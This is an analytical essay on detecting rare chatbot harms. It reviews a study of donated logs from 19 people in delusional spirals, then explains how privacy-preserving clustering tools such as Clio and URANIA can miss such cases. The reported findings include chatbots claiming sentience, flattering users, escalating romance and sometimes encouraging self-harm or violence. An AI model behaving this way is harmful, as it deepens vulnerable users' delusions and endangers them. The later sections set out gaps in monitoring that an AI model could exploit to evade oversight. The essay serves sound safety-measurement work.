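The most detailed evidence on delusions comes from people who came forward. In March 2026, Jared Moore, the Stanford researcher who had criticised Anthropic's pushback measure, published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* with colleagues. From September 2025 to January 2026, the team had invited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their conversations. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

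The researchers obtained usable logs from 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for a single message, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

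To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves. Cohen's kappa between the model and the majority of human raters was 0.566, and agreement among the humans was 0.613 on a similar measure. Agreement between the model and people was much lower for some codes, and only 0.08 for the code that marked when the chatbot claimed abilities it lacked.

Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They did not read all the unflagged messages, so the true numbers could be higher, especially if people used euphemisms.

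The main findings were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.
- The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and it did so in every log but one.
- In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.
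- After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.
- After violent messages, it encouraged the violence a third of the time, according to the introduction and a chart, though another passage gives 17%.

### Why the logs give no prevalence

These percentages don't show how many chatbot users become delusional. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample of 19 included only people who had delusions.

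The number of volunteers doesn't show how many people were affected either, because the logs don't reveal what share of affected people came forward. The 19 participants would imply 190 affected people if one in ten came forward with a usable log, but 1.9 million if one in 100,000 did.

The study also has no comparison group. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, or more than 80% according to another passage, but the logs can't show how far this exceeds the rate for other users. One sycophancy code covers messages that summarise what the user has just said, which chatbots often do in ordinary conversations. The researchers say that several of their codes can apply to people without delusions.

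Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and expressed more affection. The researchers acknowledge that they found only correlations.

The logs show that these exchanges happened on products the public uses. They record the order of events, which statistics about separate conversations can't do, and they give other researchers something specific to look for. A company could apply the same 28 codes to a random sample of its own traffic to estimate how common each coded behaviour is. The researchers also ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with outside scientists, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

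### How a real behaviour can leave no cluster

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse. A harmful conversation can disappear at several points in the analysis.

Usage studies leave some conversations out of their data. Clio's public results exclude business customers, Anthropic's 2025 study also excluded content creation and short roleplay, and the ChatGPT study excluded deleted conversations. One of the 19 people in the delusions study began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A filter that excludes content creation could have removed the conversation where this started. Sharma and colleagues screened out users with malicious aims, so their count could miss someone who planned to attack a neighbour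 because of a delusion.

The analyst's question determines what the model records about the remaining conversations. Anthropic looked separately at conversations with at least 50 user messages, a likely place to find delusional spirals. It reported that people discussed trauma, conflicts at work and AI consciousness. But "AI consciousness" could describe either a calm philosophical discussion or a chatbot telling someone that they had awakened it.

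A delusion can also develop across many conversations. The 19 participants had about 250 conversations each on average, and half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. Some participants wrote messages to preserve the personality of "their" chatbot and pasted them into new conversations. A model given only one of these conversations might reasonably label it as roleplay. Clio and the December study analysed each conversation separately. Hierarchical summarisation, Anthropic's method for reviewing one user's interactions together, is better suited to this problem.

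A summary may leave the harmful behaviour out. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 93% accurate for random conversations and 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. When a summary omitted something, it usually kept the more harmful requests. This is reassuring about harmful requests, but a person with a delusion may ask only for help with a theory of physics. The harm is then in Claude's reply, which a summary of the request doesn't cover.

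Even if the summary mentions the behaviour, the cluster's title may not. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a cluster called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Among real conversations from 2024, it found a cluster titled "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". That cluster may have contained nothing worrying, but it would probably have had the same title if a few of the conversations had been with people who believed their dreams were instructions.

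Suppose a cluster of 150 conversations includes four in which Claude encouraged a delusion. The model that names the cluster receives only 50 of the 150 summaries, so there is about a 19% chance that none of the four is included. Even if all four are included, the name probably won't mention them, because the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

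Finally, the cluster may be too small to publish. Anthropic has not published Clio's minimum cluster size, but suppose it were 25 conversations. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about ten cases on average, and only about one such sample in 20,000 will contain 25 or more. Yet on a service with 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day. A 95% chance of getting at least 25 cases would require a sample of about 3.4 million, even if Clio recognised every case and put them all in one cluster.

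A minimum number of accounts hides different cases than a minimum number of conversations does. The 19 participants' 4,761 conversations would meet a minimum of 25 conversations but not a minimum of 25 accounts.

These losses multiply. Suppose the sample covers 80% of the conversations where the behaviour occurs. Half of those are recognisable without seeing the user's other conversations, the summary mentions the behaviour in half of the recognisable ones, and half of the remainder end up in a cluster whose title describes it. The share of cases that an analyst could find is

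0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

The sensitivity of the whole method is 10%, although no single step loses more than half of the cases. The analyst could expect to find one of the ten cases in the million conversations.

### What a formal privacy guarantee costs

Stronger privacy protection can hide even more. Liu and colleagues measured this for URANIA, their differentially private alternative to Clio. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection by limiting how much any one conversation can influence the published results.

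The URANIA paper compares the topics URANIA found in a public collection of chatbot conversations, at several privacy levels, with those found by the paper's simplified version of Clio. The table shows the share of topics that URANIA captured. The ε shown is for the clustering step only, so it is just part of the total ε.

| Privacy level | ε for clustering | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
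| Very low | 10 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy level to 300 at the high level. Moving from very low to low privacy removed only 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which ones.

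The random noise added to cluster sizes probably causes little of this damage. At the setting Liu and colleagues used, it changes a count by no more than two conversations about 93% of the time. They mainly blame the private clustering algorithm, which produces fewer usable centres as privacy tightens and places some centres where there are no conversations. A better algorithm might therefore lose fewer topics at the same level of privacy.

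Readers of the published clusters might not notice that topics are missing. A language model comparing summaries from the private and non-private systems chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. The private summaries' similarity in meaning to their nearest non-private counterparts also stayed about the same at every privacy level. Both tests measure only the quality of the clusters that remain, so a system could score well after losing most of its topics.

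URANIA's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. Someone with 250 conversations gets weaker protection, because those conversations together can affect the results more than any single one. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a person's whole history as an open problem. Doing so would probably make the results less detailed, since the method would have to hide the influence of many conversations.

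### What finding nothing can rule out

An analyst who searches a random sample and finds no cases can still calculate how common the behaviour might be. In a 1983 article for doctors titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained a shortcut called the rule of three. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

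p = 3 / n

If a million conversations contain no cases of a behaviour, it could still occur in up to three conversations per million, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to 300 cases a day.

The rule assumes that the analyst would recognise every case. If the method has a sensitivity Se, the limit becomes

p = 3 / (Se × n)

At 10% sensitivity, the limit is therefore ten times as high, at 30 per million or 3,000 a day.

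A missing cluster is weaker evidence than a search that finds no cases. With a minimum of 25 conversations, the analysis could have found 24 and published nothing. The upper limit for 24 cases is about 34 divided by n, which gives these limits for a sample of a million:

| Result | Limit at 100% sensitivity | Limit at 10% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No cases found | 3 per million (300 a day) | 30 per million (3,000 a day) |
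| No cluster of 25 or more | 34 per million (3,400 a day) | 340 per million (34,000 a day) |

In the bottom right-hand corner, a behaviour could occur in one of every 3,000 conversations and still leave no cluster.

In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues detected no actualised value judgement distortion in 1.5 million conversations. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about two per million conversations. But their method could detect a case only if the user acknowledged the harm in the same conversation. If one in 100 affected users did so, the limit would rise to 200 per million, or 20,000 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations.

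They warn against reading their result as evidence of absence, and their own data support this. The study reports how users rated such cases, so the same prompts evidently found some among about 560,000 user-rated conversations. That sample was smaller, but it covered more than a year and included only people who had chosen to give feedback.

### When a missing cluster is evidence

The absence of a cluster is informative when the method would probably have found the behaviour if it were there. Suppose someone claims that Claude encourages delusions in one of every 10,000 conversations. A million conversations would contain about 100 cases. The table shows the probability of finding at least 25 of them, assuming they all end up in one cluster. The last column is for a reader who initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and thinks that the behaviour never happens if the claim is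 false.

| Sensitivity | Cases found on average | Chance of a visible cluster if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after no cluster appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Under 0.01% | 50% |
| 20% | 20 | 16% | 46% |
| 30% | 30 | 84% | 14% |
| 50% | 50 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

A missing cluster is strong evidence against the claim at 50% sensitivity, but at 10% it is no evidence either way, because the cluster would be missing whether or not the claim was true. Companies rarely report the sensitivity, so readers usually can't tell which conclusion a published chart supports.

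An analyst who knows what to look for can do better by asking about it directly and counting cases. If the claim is true, even a search that detects only 10% of cases would find about ten on average, with a one in 22,000 chance of finding none. The analyst would still have to check for false alarms, but ten conversations are easy to read if users have given permission.

The analyst can also search where cases are most likely. Suppose delusional spirals occur in one of every 100,000 conversations, and half of them occur in the 1% of conversations with at least 50 user messages. They would then occur in one of every 2,000 of these long conversations, and a million long conversations would contain about 500 cases. To estimate the total across all conversations, the analyst can also sample shorter ones and weight each group by its share of traffic.

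The absence of a cluster is more informative when the same analysis has found that pattern before. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of spam accounts that it removed in 2024. If staff repeated the analysis a month later and found no such cluster, that would be reasonable evidence that the network had not returned at the same scale. It would not rule out a smaller network, or one that gave each account a different topic.

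### Planting known cases

A company can measure sensitivity by adding known cases to a sample and checking how many the analysis finds. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them.

The company could collect 200 conversations in which clinicians agree that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, mix them with ordinary conversations, and run the analysis without telling the analysts which ones it had added. Suppose that 150 of the 200 pass the initial screen, 110 have summaries that mention the behaviour, and 60 end up in clusters whose titles describe it. Sensitivity would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The screen and the clustering would each lose 50 cases and the summaries 40, which shows where the method needs work.

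The number of conversations planted at one time matters, because 200 similar conversations could form a cluster when ten would not. To test a behaviour that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, the company should add ten cases to a million conversations and repeat this 20 times with different cases. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, of which $45 was for the summaries. At those 2024 prices, 20 runs on a million conversations would cost about $1,200 if the company reused the summaries of the ordinary conversations.

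Tamkin and colleagues tested something close to this by generating 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 harmful or worrying topics, such as academic cheating and fringe conspiracy theories. Clio assigned 84% of them to the correct topic, compared with 94% in their artificial dataset of everyday topics. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to engage with harmful material explains part of the gap, because it may have affected both Clio's labels and the quality of the artificial conversations.

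The test shows that Clio can identify harmful topics when they are common. It did not test whether Clio would detect ten cases in a million conversations. Each topic made up about 5% of the dataset, or roughly 1,000 conversations, and there was no ordinary traffic to obscure them. For the 84% figure, the researchers also gave Clio the list of 18 topics to match its clusters against. In a separate run of the test without the list, Clio created sensible categories of its own, including one for academic cheating.

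Sharma and colleagues' test of their initial screen measured the sensitivity of only one step, and the later steps can miss cases too.

Planted cases also need to resemble real ones. An artificial conversation whose user announces in the first message that the government is controlling their thoughts would be easier to detect than a real one that reaches the same point after three weeks of talking about physics. Donated logs would make a better test, if their owners agreed to this use. But people who donate logs have often suffered serious harm and recognised it, so a method that finds their conversations may miss milder cases, or conversations with people who still believe what the chatbot told them.
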